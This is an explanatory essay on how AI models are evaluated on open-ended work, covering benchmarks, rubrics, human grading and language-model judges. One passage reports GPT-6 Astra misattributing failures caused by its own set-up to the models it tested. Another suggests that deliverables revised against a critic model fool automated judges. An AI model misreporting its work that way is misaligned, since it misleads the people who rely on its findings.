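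Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, which are easier to check automatically. Naam estimates the gap at 33 to 41 times for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. He attributes it to the way people build benchmarks, because a test with mechanical scoring has to use clear-cut tasks and leave out messier ones. Naam also extrapolated METR's trend to the best models of September 2026 and got a time horizon of 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

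An 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections to his post, so those figures may be less damning than they look. Real requests can include some that nobody could complete, for example because the data no longer exist. Suppose 19% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model then has to succeed on nearly 99% of the possible ones, which means odds of 80 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On METR's curve, if a model's 50% horizon is normally five times its 80% horizon, the impossible requests shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of about 32 but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.7. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

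Given this factor of 33, a user shouldn't treat a horizon from METR's chart as the length of task they can safely hand over. However, the factor doesn't mean that models are 33 times less capable at work than on tests.

### The missing-context reply

The main defence of benchmark scores is that real tasks often lack information the model needs. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply everything relevant to a task and little else. APEX-Agents adds duplicate files and half-finished projects to make the work more realistic, but none of the three includes a whole company's policies, processes and strategy. A model might write an excellent price quote on GDPval and a useless one at work because nobody told it about the customer's standing discount. On this view, the benchmark measured the model's ability correctly, and the shortfall is mostly what Majumdar calls δ_r,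 much of which the user can remove by supplying the missing facts.

A quote without the discount is wrong either way, but what the user can do about it depends on the cause. If facts were missing, they can add them and ask again, but if the model isn't good enough, a longer request will only waste time.

It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course website with tests. After he complained, the model produced a childish game that involved ringing bells. It needed only minutes to fix each problem but identified none of them on its own. Mollick wondered whether the cause was a difference in taste, his own unclear instructions, or a weakness in the model. His request had already included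 the word "fun", so unclear instructions are probably not the whole explanation.

People also start new jobs without much context, and they deal with this by asking questions. Brand and Burnham note that all three benchmarks consist of a single fixed request followed by a single set of outputs. A model that guesses where a good employee would ask a question isn't penalized, because the request already contains the answer to that question. In an office, the same habit could ruin the work. Some of what looks like a lack of context is therefore a failure to ask for it, and these benchmarks don't test whether a model would ask.

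There is also evidence that models are weak on tasks where context matters less. METR had models score philosophical arguments, which don't depend on a company's files, and the models did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. However, it rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as narrowly above its bar for this work, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Missing context probably explains part of the gap between tests and real use, but nobody has shown how much. A company could measure this by giving agents the same delegated tasks twice, once with the researcher's usual instructions and once with a full briefing.

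### Evaluation by the user at the time of the task

If the right output depends on what one person needs that day, a fixed test can't include it. Harvard computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Glassman conclude that when personal context matters most, the "gold standard" should be users' own evaluation of the output as they do the task.

Developers could test older systems in advance. They could try a program that reads handwritten digits on samples from a new country before using it there, and they could compare a news summariser's output with summaries that journalists had written. But nobody can list all the documents that people will ask a language model to summarise, so no sample can cover them. Even with such a list, users would disagree about the answers. For example, a model asked how a city should spend its public-works budget might suggest ideas that a cyclist loves but a long-distance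 commuter finds useless.

Doshi-Velez and Glassman apply the argument to writing summaries and generating ideas. They accept that factual questions have better-established checks, such as links to sources. They note that people already evaluate some outputs as they use them. For example, an email program marks a message as possible spam but leaves the decision to the reader, and a spelling checker underlines a word without changing it.

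In those cases the user can see the doubtful item. With a summary, the worst mistake may be an omission, such as a drug interaction left out of the summary of a patient's records. A doctor can't notice the omission by reading the summary more carefully, and reading all the records would defeat the summary's purpose. Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest having the system also summarise what it left out, or group the omitted material so that a reader can scan it. They warn that the second summary could also sound confident and be wrong.

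All this takes work from the user, and nobody can repeat or compare the results as they can with a benchmark. If a cyclist likes one version's ideas in March and a commuter dislikes the next version's in June, the city has learned almost nothing about which version is better, because the person, the request and the standard all changed along with the model. Even one user can't repeat the test exactly. After reading a first market-entry plan, the garden-tool firm knows more about what it wants, so it will judge the second plan by a different standard.

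A user can recover some of this by saving requests, running both versions on them and judging the outputs without knowing which version produced them. But the sample is usually small. Suppose that on 50 saved requests the user prefers the new version 12 times, the old one 5 times, and sees no difference on 33. The new version leads by 14 percentage points, but the paired 95% interval runs from about −2 to 30, so the two could still be equally good. The saved requests are also a small benchmark, and the user's next request may not resemble any of them.

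## How people grade open-ended work

When no automated checker can score an output, an organisation can pay experts in the field to grade it. They might compare the output with a professional's work without knowing which is which, or mark it against a rubric. A model can do well by one method and poorly by the other, because an output can be better than the professional's and still miss some of the rubric's requirements.

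### Blind comparison with a professional

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of paid work, relies mainly on comparison. According to OpenAI's 2025 paper on it, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks for the 44 occupations, based on their own work. Each task has a request, the files needed to carry it out, and the professional's finished product, which took about seven hours on average. A comparison then goes like this:

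1. The model receives the same request and files as the professional and produces its own version.
2. The evaluator removes names and anything else that would identify who made each version.
3. Another expert in the same occupation reads the request and the versions, and decides which is better or calls a tie.
4. The evaluator repeats this over many tasks and counts the results.

Experts did this for a subset of 220 tasks, and one comparison took them more than an hour on average.

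The way evaluators count ties can greatly change how good a model looks. Suppose a model is compared with a professional on 100 tasks, and it wins 40, ties 30 and loses 30. The model matched or beat the professional on 70% of the tasks, but the professional matched or beat the model on 60%. Counting each tie as half a win gives the model 55%, slightly better than even.

Comparing two versions lets an expert take anything into account, including faults nobody anticipated. But the result is only relative. If both versions of a tax memo overlook a filing deadline, the tidier one may win, and a client who relied on it would still pay the penalty. A model's version can also lose to an outstanding professional's and still be usable. The same model would win more often if the evaluator hired weaker professionals.

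### When experts disagree

On GDPval, two experts who compared the same pair of outputs agreed 71% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time if there were no ties. OpenAI also built an automated grader, a model that makes the same comparison, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

If disagreements are mistakes, those 5 points understate the difference. Suppose one version in each pair really is better, and each expert picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

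p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives a p of about 0.82. To agree with such experts 66% of the time, the automated grader has to be right about 75% of the time, so it would make about 25 mistakes in 100 comparisons, while an expert would make 18. On the same assumptions, a majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, so a second and third opinion would be well worth paying for.

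Experts may disagree because their preferences differ, not because some are mistaken. If one lawyer prefers a short memo and another a thorough one, a vote among three lawyers only shows which preference is more common. Differing preferences partly explained the disagreement over the product ideas that Hirota and colleagues studied, since a model judge could learn to predict an individual expert's scores.

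When experts disagree, an evaluator can look into why by giving the same experts some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. If experts contradict their own earlier verdicts, they are judging inconsistently, and averaging will help. If they repeat their own verdicts but still differ from one another, they probably have different standards, and somebody has to decide whose standard matters. For a memo that one client will read, the standard that matters is presumably the client's.

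### Scoring against a rubric

With a rubric, someone who knows the work lists what a good output needs before anyone marks it, splits the list into separate criteria, and sometimes gives the important ones more weight. The grader then marks each one, and the score is

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

The weights can make a large difference to the score. Suppose a tax memo meets nine of its ten criteria but gets the amount of tax wrong. It scores 90% if the criteria have equal weights, but 64% (9 out of 14) if the correct amount has a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1. The client can't use the memo in either case. An evaluator who wants to know whether outputs are usable therefore has to make some criteria compulsory, so that meeting other criteria can't make up for failing one of these.

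Rubric marks show a developer which parts went wrong, and a second grader can check each mark. A comparison provides much less detail unless the expert also writes down reasons. But a rubric score is hard to interpret unless you know what a competent person would get. A score of 80% could be very good if professionals average 70%, or inadequate if the client needs everything on the list.

### The Epoch Automation Reports

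Epoch AI uses rubrics with a definite pass mark, set at the standard it expects of its own employees. It began with a less formal test. For *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), senior researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his work and found that he would not have used anything they produced.

One agent had to rebuild the web interface of an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but its predictions were often far from the real model's. Another agent had to move an article to a newsletter's publishing site. It copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

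The third output, an article about forecasts of AI progress, was the hardest to dismiss at a glance. Claude Opus 4.5's draft looked acceptable, but it left out some of the survey questions it was supposed to cover and gave unsupported explanations. Ho gave two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all. The next versions had graphs and links but also new problems, and he concluded that he would rather write the piece from scratch. The drafts might have scored steadily higher on a rubric, but none of them saved him the work of writing the article.

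Like Naam, Ho blamed automatic scoring for how clean benchmark tasks are, and his main example was GDPval. His criticism is only partly fair, because GDPval's main results come from human expert graders.

Epoch expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports. For the October 2026 round, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

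- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- the design of research projects

Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch graded the outputs by hand.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the outputs of the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric's criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye call this a failed task, because on their scale only 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. They would have rejected every one of these outputs or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it, and somebody still has to find and correct the mistakes. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria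 it meets may be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

One of the experiments shows how badly a missed criterion can damage the rest of a piece of work. While running a pilot study of other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them.

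This kind of mistake could easily reverse a conclusion. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time when they have room to finish. One writes at length and hits the limit in 40% of its runs, while the other is brief and hits it in 4%, so 22% of all runs fail. If an unanswered question counts as wrong, the first model scores 48% and the second 77%. The write-up could have a clear question, a correct calculation and a neat chart, and still report a large difference in ability that doesn't exist.

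Fable 5.1's failure on the graphic design task was easier to see. The model had many examples of Epoch's style but put so much information in its graph that nothing came across well, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart. In general, Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

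The October scores may make the models look slightly worse than they are. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Including that task with a score of 100% would have raised an average of 65% to about 68%, if all tasks counted equally. More importantly, employees also submit drafts that colleagues revise. Ho said that he usually gets plenty of helpful comments when he writes, whereas the models in October got none. Grading employees' first drafts with the same rubric might give a fairer comparison, since it would show how often people reach 100% on their first attempt.

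*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, which tested newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor in analysing a data centre, so a lower standard would have given less uniform results. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

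A model can average 82% on the criteria without completing any task. Suppose each task has 20 criteria and the model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all 20 on only about 2% of tasks. At 95% per criterion, it would complete 36% of tasks, and at 99% it would complete 82%. Real criteria are not independent, but the pattern probably holds roughly. The average can therefore rise for a long time while the model completes almost no tasks, and then, within a short period, many tasks may become possible to hand over.

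The 17-point gap between the two leading models is uncertain because each result comes from only a handful of tasks. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. The paired standard error would then be 20/√11, or about 6 points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 29 points. Fable 5.2 would be ahead, but the size of its lead would be unclear. It is much more certain that no model passed, at least on Epoch's work and by its standard.

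Hand grading against an absolute standard is rare, partly because it is slow. Another example is the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept a freelance project. The best score is 16%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR has also moved towards work that only people can grade. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to those behind METR's time horizon. Models did poorly on two of the new tasks: designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments.

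METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, yet Newsroom America also quotes METR as rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The article doesn't define the bar, but these judgments can both be true if a design could clear it without being good enough for METR to use. The best models have probably come close to producing a useful design.

"Useful" is also a demanding standard for this task. Even a sound evaluation would fail if it measured something METR already measures. The result would be easier to interpret if we knew how METR's researchers rate their colleagues' proposals when they don't know who wrote them. If they find one human proposal in ten useful, a person who submitted ten would have a 35% chance of having them all rejected.

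METR (2026) had tested Opus 5.5 before its release in September on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, probably the same philosophical arguments. Nobody has an answer key for how convincing an argument is, so the standard presumably comes from people's ratings, and a model does badly if its scores differ from theirs more than another person's would. The model might fail to identify a flaw in the argument, or identify it but give it less weight than the raters do. A single agreement score can't distinguish these cases, but the model's written reasons might show which one occurred.

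Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR can run the same coding tests on models released a year apart, but to compare the models on a design task, its researchers also have to apply the same standards a year later, after reading many more designs.

### An output that meets every criterion

Imagine that the garden-tool firm grades its market-entry plan for Brazil with a rubric of five criteria, and the plan meets them all.

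| Criterion | What the plan contains |
|---|---|
| Estimates the size of the market and gives a source | A figure from a trade association, correctly cited |
| Compares at least three ways of entering | Online sales, a distributor and a local sales office, with a recommendation to use a distributor |
| Names possible partners | Four distributors, all of which exist |
| Gives a budget for the first year | A complete table that adds up |
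| Covers the main risks | Currency, import duties and late payment, each with a response |

The budget, however, pays for an office in São Paulo and six employees, which the firm needs only if it opens its own sales office. It leaves out the distributor's margin, which could be the largest cost of the route the plan recommends. The firm can't carry out the recommendation with this budget, and correcting the budget might change the recommendation. Every section looks fine when a grader reads it with one criterion in mind, so the plan scores 100%.

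The firm could add a criterion that the budget must match the recommended route. The next plan might meet that criterion but propose a March launch with a distributor who needs a year to register the products. Sections can contradict one another in more ways than anyone can list. A general criterion such as "the firm could act on this plan" would cover them all, but the grader would then have to make the overall judgement that the rubric was meant to replace. An expert comparing two whole plans is more likely to notice a contradiction, if they read both carefully.

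Omissions are even harder to cover. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that supplies data and experts to AI developers, describes a client called Anna who wants to know whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would eventually lose the tax break. She must have lived in the condo for at least two of the five years before the sale, and she moved out in August 2024, so she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027.

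The agent didn't mention that deadline. A rubric written from Anna's question would probably require only a correct verdict on each date, so the answer would get full marks. If the sale then fell through and she took a year to find another buyer, she could lose the tax break. A tax adviser would know to add the deadline to the rubric, but Anna went to the agent because she didn't know such things.

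### Criteria that shift during grading

People often notice what a rubric lacks only when they see an output that passes and shouldn't. Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of EvalGen, their tool for helping developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. Nine practitioners used the tool, which suggested criteria and asked them to mark outputs as good or bad. As they read more outputs, they added criteria for failures they hadn't expected and reinterpreted existing ones.

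Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Graders need criteria to judge outputs, but they have to judge outputs to work out those criteria. The study had only nine participants, so it shows that criteria drift happens but gives little indication of how much it changes scores.

The study used a fairly simple task in which the model had to extract well-known names from tweets and leave out hashtags. The rule is unclear when a tweet mentions a company only as "#Nike", because the grader has to decide whether "Nike", without the symbol, breaks it. Either decision changes what the rule means, and the new meaning may not match the marks the grader has already given.

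Drift in a grader's criteria can distort a comparison between two versions of a model. Suppose someone grades 50 outputs from the old version and then 50 from the new one. Between the two batches, they decide that outputs should state their assumptions, which 10 outputs in each batch fail to do. If they apply this criterion only to the second batch, the new version loses up to 10 passes, or 20 percentage points, for a fault that both versions share. Grading both versions' outputs together in random order would remove most of this bias, and regrading the outputs marked before the criterion changed would remove the rest.

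Writing the rubric after reading the outputs also only partly solves the problem. If a company bases its criteria on the old version's mistakes, a new version that makes different mistakes may score higher without being any better. The company can reduce this risk by drafting the criteria from a sample of both versions' outputs, then grading other outputs without changing the criteria.

A grader can also become more lenient without changing the criteria. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight of the 234 entries to a three-day AI safety competition. The organisers estimated twenty to thirty minutes per report, and he read seven of the eight in one evening. He expected his standard to slip, so he wrote down his criteria before he started and used a script to check his marks. The script showed that he had lowered his standard by three quarters of a level as he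 went.

The evidence comes from one judge and eight reports, but the shift is large for someone who was trying to prevent it. If two equally good reports had been first and last in his pile, the last could have got a visibly better mark. When several judges read the same entries, giving each judge a different order spreads the effect across the entries. A person grading alone can re-mark the first few reports after finishing the last, without looking at the earlier marks.

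## Using a language model as the grader

If an expert needs an hour to grade each output, 10,000 outputs will keep five or six people busy for a year. A model judge is much faster and cheaper, so evaluators now use one for a lot of open-ended work that no checker can score. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the basic set-up as

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the output to grade, C is everything else the judge receives, and ŷ is the judge's verdict. C usually includes the user's request and grading instructions, and sometimes a rubric or a reference answer. The verdict can be a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two outputs.

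The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as models are added. Six models make 15 pairs per question, and 60 models make 1,770. Scoring each output separately takes only 60 verdicts per question for 60 models, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that separate scores can miss small differences. They are also likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge changes.

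A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. When compared with people's scores, GPT-4's scores fell into only three distinct groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. A rise from 6 to 9 might therefore not reflect a better answer.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) also lists several biases that other researchers have found in model judges. Models rate their own outputs more favourably than other models' outputs, prefer long answers and answers with lists regardless of quality, and can favour an option because of its position. Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because the evaluator can ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only if both verdicts agree. Length bias is harder, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Dorner and colleagues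 doubt that anyone could list every bias and correct for each one.

### Measuring agreement with people

The usual way to test a judge is to have people grade some of the same outputs. In the best-known early test, from 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

High agreement can hide a large error in the average. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge's grades with people's grades for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Both the judge and the people had the official answers.

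| | People said correct | People said incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge said correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge said incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and people agreed on 88.3% of the answers. But people accepted 72.0% and the judge only 62.1%, so a report based on the judge's grades would put the model's score about 10 points too low. The judge was stricter and, for example, failed answers that were consistent with the facts but short on detail.

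Some agreement happens by chance. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if the two graders gave their verdicts independently, each at their usual rate. In the table, e is 55.3%, so kappa is about 0.74. Two people who graded the answers reached 0.88. A rule that called every answer correct would agree with people 72% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

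The judge accepted 85% of the answers that people accepted (p) and rejected 97% of those that people rejected (q). q matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on an output, because a judge with a low q often accepts bad answers.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how a judge that works on older models can fail on newer ones. The paper uses 240 freelance projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

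They first tried a separate rubric for each project, but found that work such as a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. They now have trained evaluators compare the model's whole deliverable with the professional's, using a three-point scale:

1. A reasonable client would not accept the model's work.
2. A client would accept it, and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's.
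3. A client would accept it, and it is better than the professional's.

The *automation rate* is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show that they agreed on which projects to accept, because the best model at the time had an automation rate of only 2.5%. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

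Human grading became more expensive as the number of models grew, so the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that runs the index with Scale AI, built an automated judge. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the judge as an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them as a client would, and decides whether a client would accept the model's work. The Center tuned one threshold so that the judge's acceptance rate on four older models roughly matched that of human graders. It then ran the judge on two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

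| Model | People accepted | Judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

On 240 projects, the judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and people accepted 15. Even if the judge's 43 included all 15, about two thirds of its approvals were wrong. Rejecting every deliverable would have matched people's decisions on 93.75% of the projects, while the judge matched them on at most 88.3%.

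The overall rates also show that the judge itself became less reliable. Among deliverables that people rejected, it accepted at most about 3% of those from the older models and at least 12% of those from GPT-5.5.

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image, but it had made it with an image generator, and its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. To catch this, a grader has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry. The Center for AI Safety argues that current agents are weak at operating the software this requires, so a judge built from one has the same weakness as the models it grades. Older models' work probably needed less inspection because more of their failures were obvious.

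Another possible cause is how the newer models revised their work. A separate critic model reviewed each deliverable, and the working model revised it until it passed the review or the budget ran out. The final versions may therefore have been unusually likely to pass a model's review. The Center doesn't test this explanation, but it could by running the judge on GPT-5.5's first drafts and comparing the judge's verdicts with people's.

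Retraining a judge might not fix the problem for long. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that judges trained for grading can be smaller and more robust to common biases than general models. But a judge trained on today's outputs may still miss the more convincing mistakes in next year's.

### Right order, wrong level

The judge greatly overstated both new models' rates but ranked the models almost as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings (1 means the same order). The judge separated GPT-5.5 from Opus 4.8 by only two projects, and people separated them by five. Neither gap is large enough to show which is better, so the correlation mostly means that the judge put both new models above the old ones.

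A judge that makes mistakes at the same rates for every model keeps the order, much as evenly spread errors in an answer key do. If a share b of a model's outputs is really acceptable, the judge accepts a share

(1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b

If p and q are the same for every model and p + q is more than 1, the measured score rises linearly with b. With the legal judge's error rates, a model that is right 72% of the time scores 62%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 69%, so the better model still ranks higher. Dorner and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated judge that reproduced the correct answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a random wrong one. It ranked models on MMLU almost perfectly.

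On the Remote Labor Index, q was not the same for every model. The ranking still held because the models that did more acceptable work also produced more convincing failures. It could easily change if a weaker model produced more convincing failures than a stronger one. Suppose clients would accept 10% of one model's work and 5% of another's, and the judge accepts all of that work. If the judge also mistakenly accepts another 5% of the better model's work and 20% of the worse model's, the worse model scores 25% and the better one 15%.

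Dorner and colleagues describe a case in which the ranking is reversed. Suppose a judge gets 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the evaluator uses its answers as the key. Two new models get 88 and 92 right, each including all 84 that the judge got right. Whenever a model corrects one of the judge's mistakes, its answer is marked wrong, so the first model loses four points and scores 96, while the better model loses eight and scores 92.

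Real models don't fit this pattern so neatly, but the problem occurs in milder forms. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on MMLU, to grade the ten leading models on that benchmark, their order changed a lot. They also proved that a judge that agrees with the truth at rate r is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). For the legal judge, with its 88.3% agreement, that gap is 23 points. This is the worst case, but leading models often differ by only a few points.

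### When the judge doesn't know the answer

A judge without a reference answer often has to work out the right answer itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when it can't. They collected answers from six models to 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer, with a human-written solution for reference, and counted any answer with a mistake as wrong.

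Five of the models then judged answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written reference. Krumdick and colleagues split the questions by whether the judge had answered them correctly itself. The table gives kappa for four of the judges when they graded one answer at a time.

| Judge | No reference, judge had been right | No reference, judge had been wrong | Human reference, judge had been wrong |
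|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Three of the four judges agreed with people much less on questions the judges themselves had answered incorrectly than on those they had answered correctly. The fourth, Yi, did poorly on both. Giving a judge its own answer as a reference hardly helped on the questions it had answered incorrectly, because the reference was wrong too. GPT-4o's agreement with people on those questions rose only to 0.24.

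An overall figure can hide this. GPT-4o's agreement across all questions was 0.48, higher than in either group separately. This can happen because overall kappa also rises when a judge passes more answers in the group where more are right. Suppose there are 100 answers to easy questions, 80 of them right, and 100 answers to hard questions, 20 of them right. A judge that passes every easy answer and fails every hard one doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group, so its kappa is 0 in each, but its overall kappa is 0.6.

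A good reference can make up for a weak judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more often when given human-written references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones. They also checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an established benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero instead of 3, so a judge that followed it would mark correct answers wrong.

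Newer judges may not follow the reference answer. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, noticed that some recent models have enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference, and called this both a benefit and an issue. If the judge is right, a good answer is not marked wrong because of a bad reference. But if the judge overrules a correct reference, the reference no longer protects the evaluator against the judge's errors. Medmarks uses two different judges for most of its open-ended tests, which reduces the influence of any one judge's bias but gives less protection against errors that both models share.

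The judges in *No Free Labels* are now old, and current ones could answer many of those questions. But on a novel task, the user doesn't know whether the judge could have done it correctly, so they can't tell which column of the table applies.

### Medical reasoning that sounds right

A judge can look for statements that are false or don't follow even when a task has no single right answer. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 real cases from children's urology. A small language model recommended the next step for each patient and explained why. Two physicians marked the 305 statements in its explanations as correct, incorrect, hedged or partly true. Kohli and colleagues treated everything except "correct" as faulty, because a partly true statement can still mislead a doctor.

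Eight models judged the statements directly, without a reference. They accepted 82% to 99% of the sound statements but rejected 4% to 43% of the faulty ones. (The study's introduction gives the top of that range as 41%, but its results include a judge at 43.4%.) The same kind of judge could do much better on olympiad mathematics, where DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, rejected 70% of the faulty steps, compared with 28% of the faulty statements in urology. Some of the difference may come from counting hedged statements as faulty, since a judge could reasonably accept them.

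Kohli and colleagues propose a method that uses the model only for small decisions:

1. Split the explanation into statements.
2. For each statement, take sets of earlier statements and ask a model whether they prove it, make it plausible, contradict it or do neither.
3. Discard the weak and redundant links.
4. Have an ordinary program work backwards from each statement. The statement counts as supported if at least one set of premises supports it and every premise in that set is itself supported, all the way back to the facts of the case.

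In one case, a patient had mildly enlarged veins in the scrotum and a narrowed urinary opening. The model recommended reassurance and no more imaging, while the physician wanted urination tests and follow-up imaging. The method accepted the statement that the veins were relevant. It found no support for a claim that the discomfort would go away on its own, and it rejected the recommendations because they depended on poorly supported statements.

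The method only checks whether an explanation supports its own statements. If the first statement is false and the rest follow from it, every statement can pass. A true medical statement can fail because the explanation never derives it from the case.

The best version of the method narrowly beat every direct judge on the study's main measure, which rewards a judge for handling sound and faulty statements equally well. A doctor might care more about what share of the accepted statements are faulty. That share can be calculated because the published rates are consistent with 160 sound and 145 faulty statements.

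| Method | Sound statements accepted | Faulty statements rejected | Faulty share of accepted statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 96% | 4% | 48% |
| Qwen3-30B, step by step | 59% | 51% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, step by step | 53% | 64% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, direct | 82% | 43% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90% | 41% | 37% |

Before any checking, 48% of the statements were faulty, so approval from Qwen3-30B as a direct judge gave the doctor almost no useful information. The step-by-step method improved on this, but its best version was no more reliable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging directly, and it rejected nearly half of the sound statements. It also caught more of the faulty ones, which could justify the false alarms if a doctor has time to review everything it rejects. With any of these methods, someone should still review the accepted statements before anyone acts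 on them.

### Correcting a judge's average

An evaluator who wants a trustworthy average doesn't have to choose between a biased judge and thousands of hours of human grading. People can grade a small random sample, and the difference between their verdicts and the judge's on this sample shows how far off the judge is. The corrected rate is

judge's rate on all outputs + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the sample

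Suppose a judge accepts 18% of 10,000 outputs. Experts grade 200 of them and accept 14 (7%), while the judge accepts 40 of the same 200 (20%). The judge's rate on this sample is 13 points too high, so the corrected rate for all 10,000 is 18 − 13 = 5%.

This removes the bias on average, but it can add noise. If the judge's 40 acceptances include all 14 of the experts', the corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The experts' 7% alone has a standard error of only 1.8. A better version gives the judge less weight:

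people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

The best λ here is about 0.35, which gives 7 + 0.35 × (18 − 20) = 6.3%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The experts would have had to grade about 286 outputs to get the same precision without the judge, so the 10,000 model verdicts improved precision as much as about 86 more expert grades would have.

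More verdicts from the judge would hardly help, because ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, limits how many human labels the judge can replace. Even with unlimited use of the judge, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction ρ², or about 30% in this example. Dorner and colleagues proved that, when verdicts are pass or fail and the sample is random, no unbiased method can reduce that number further without more assumptions.

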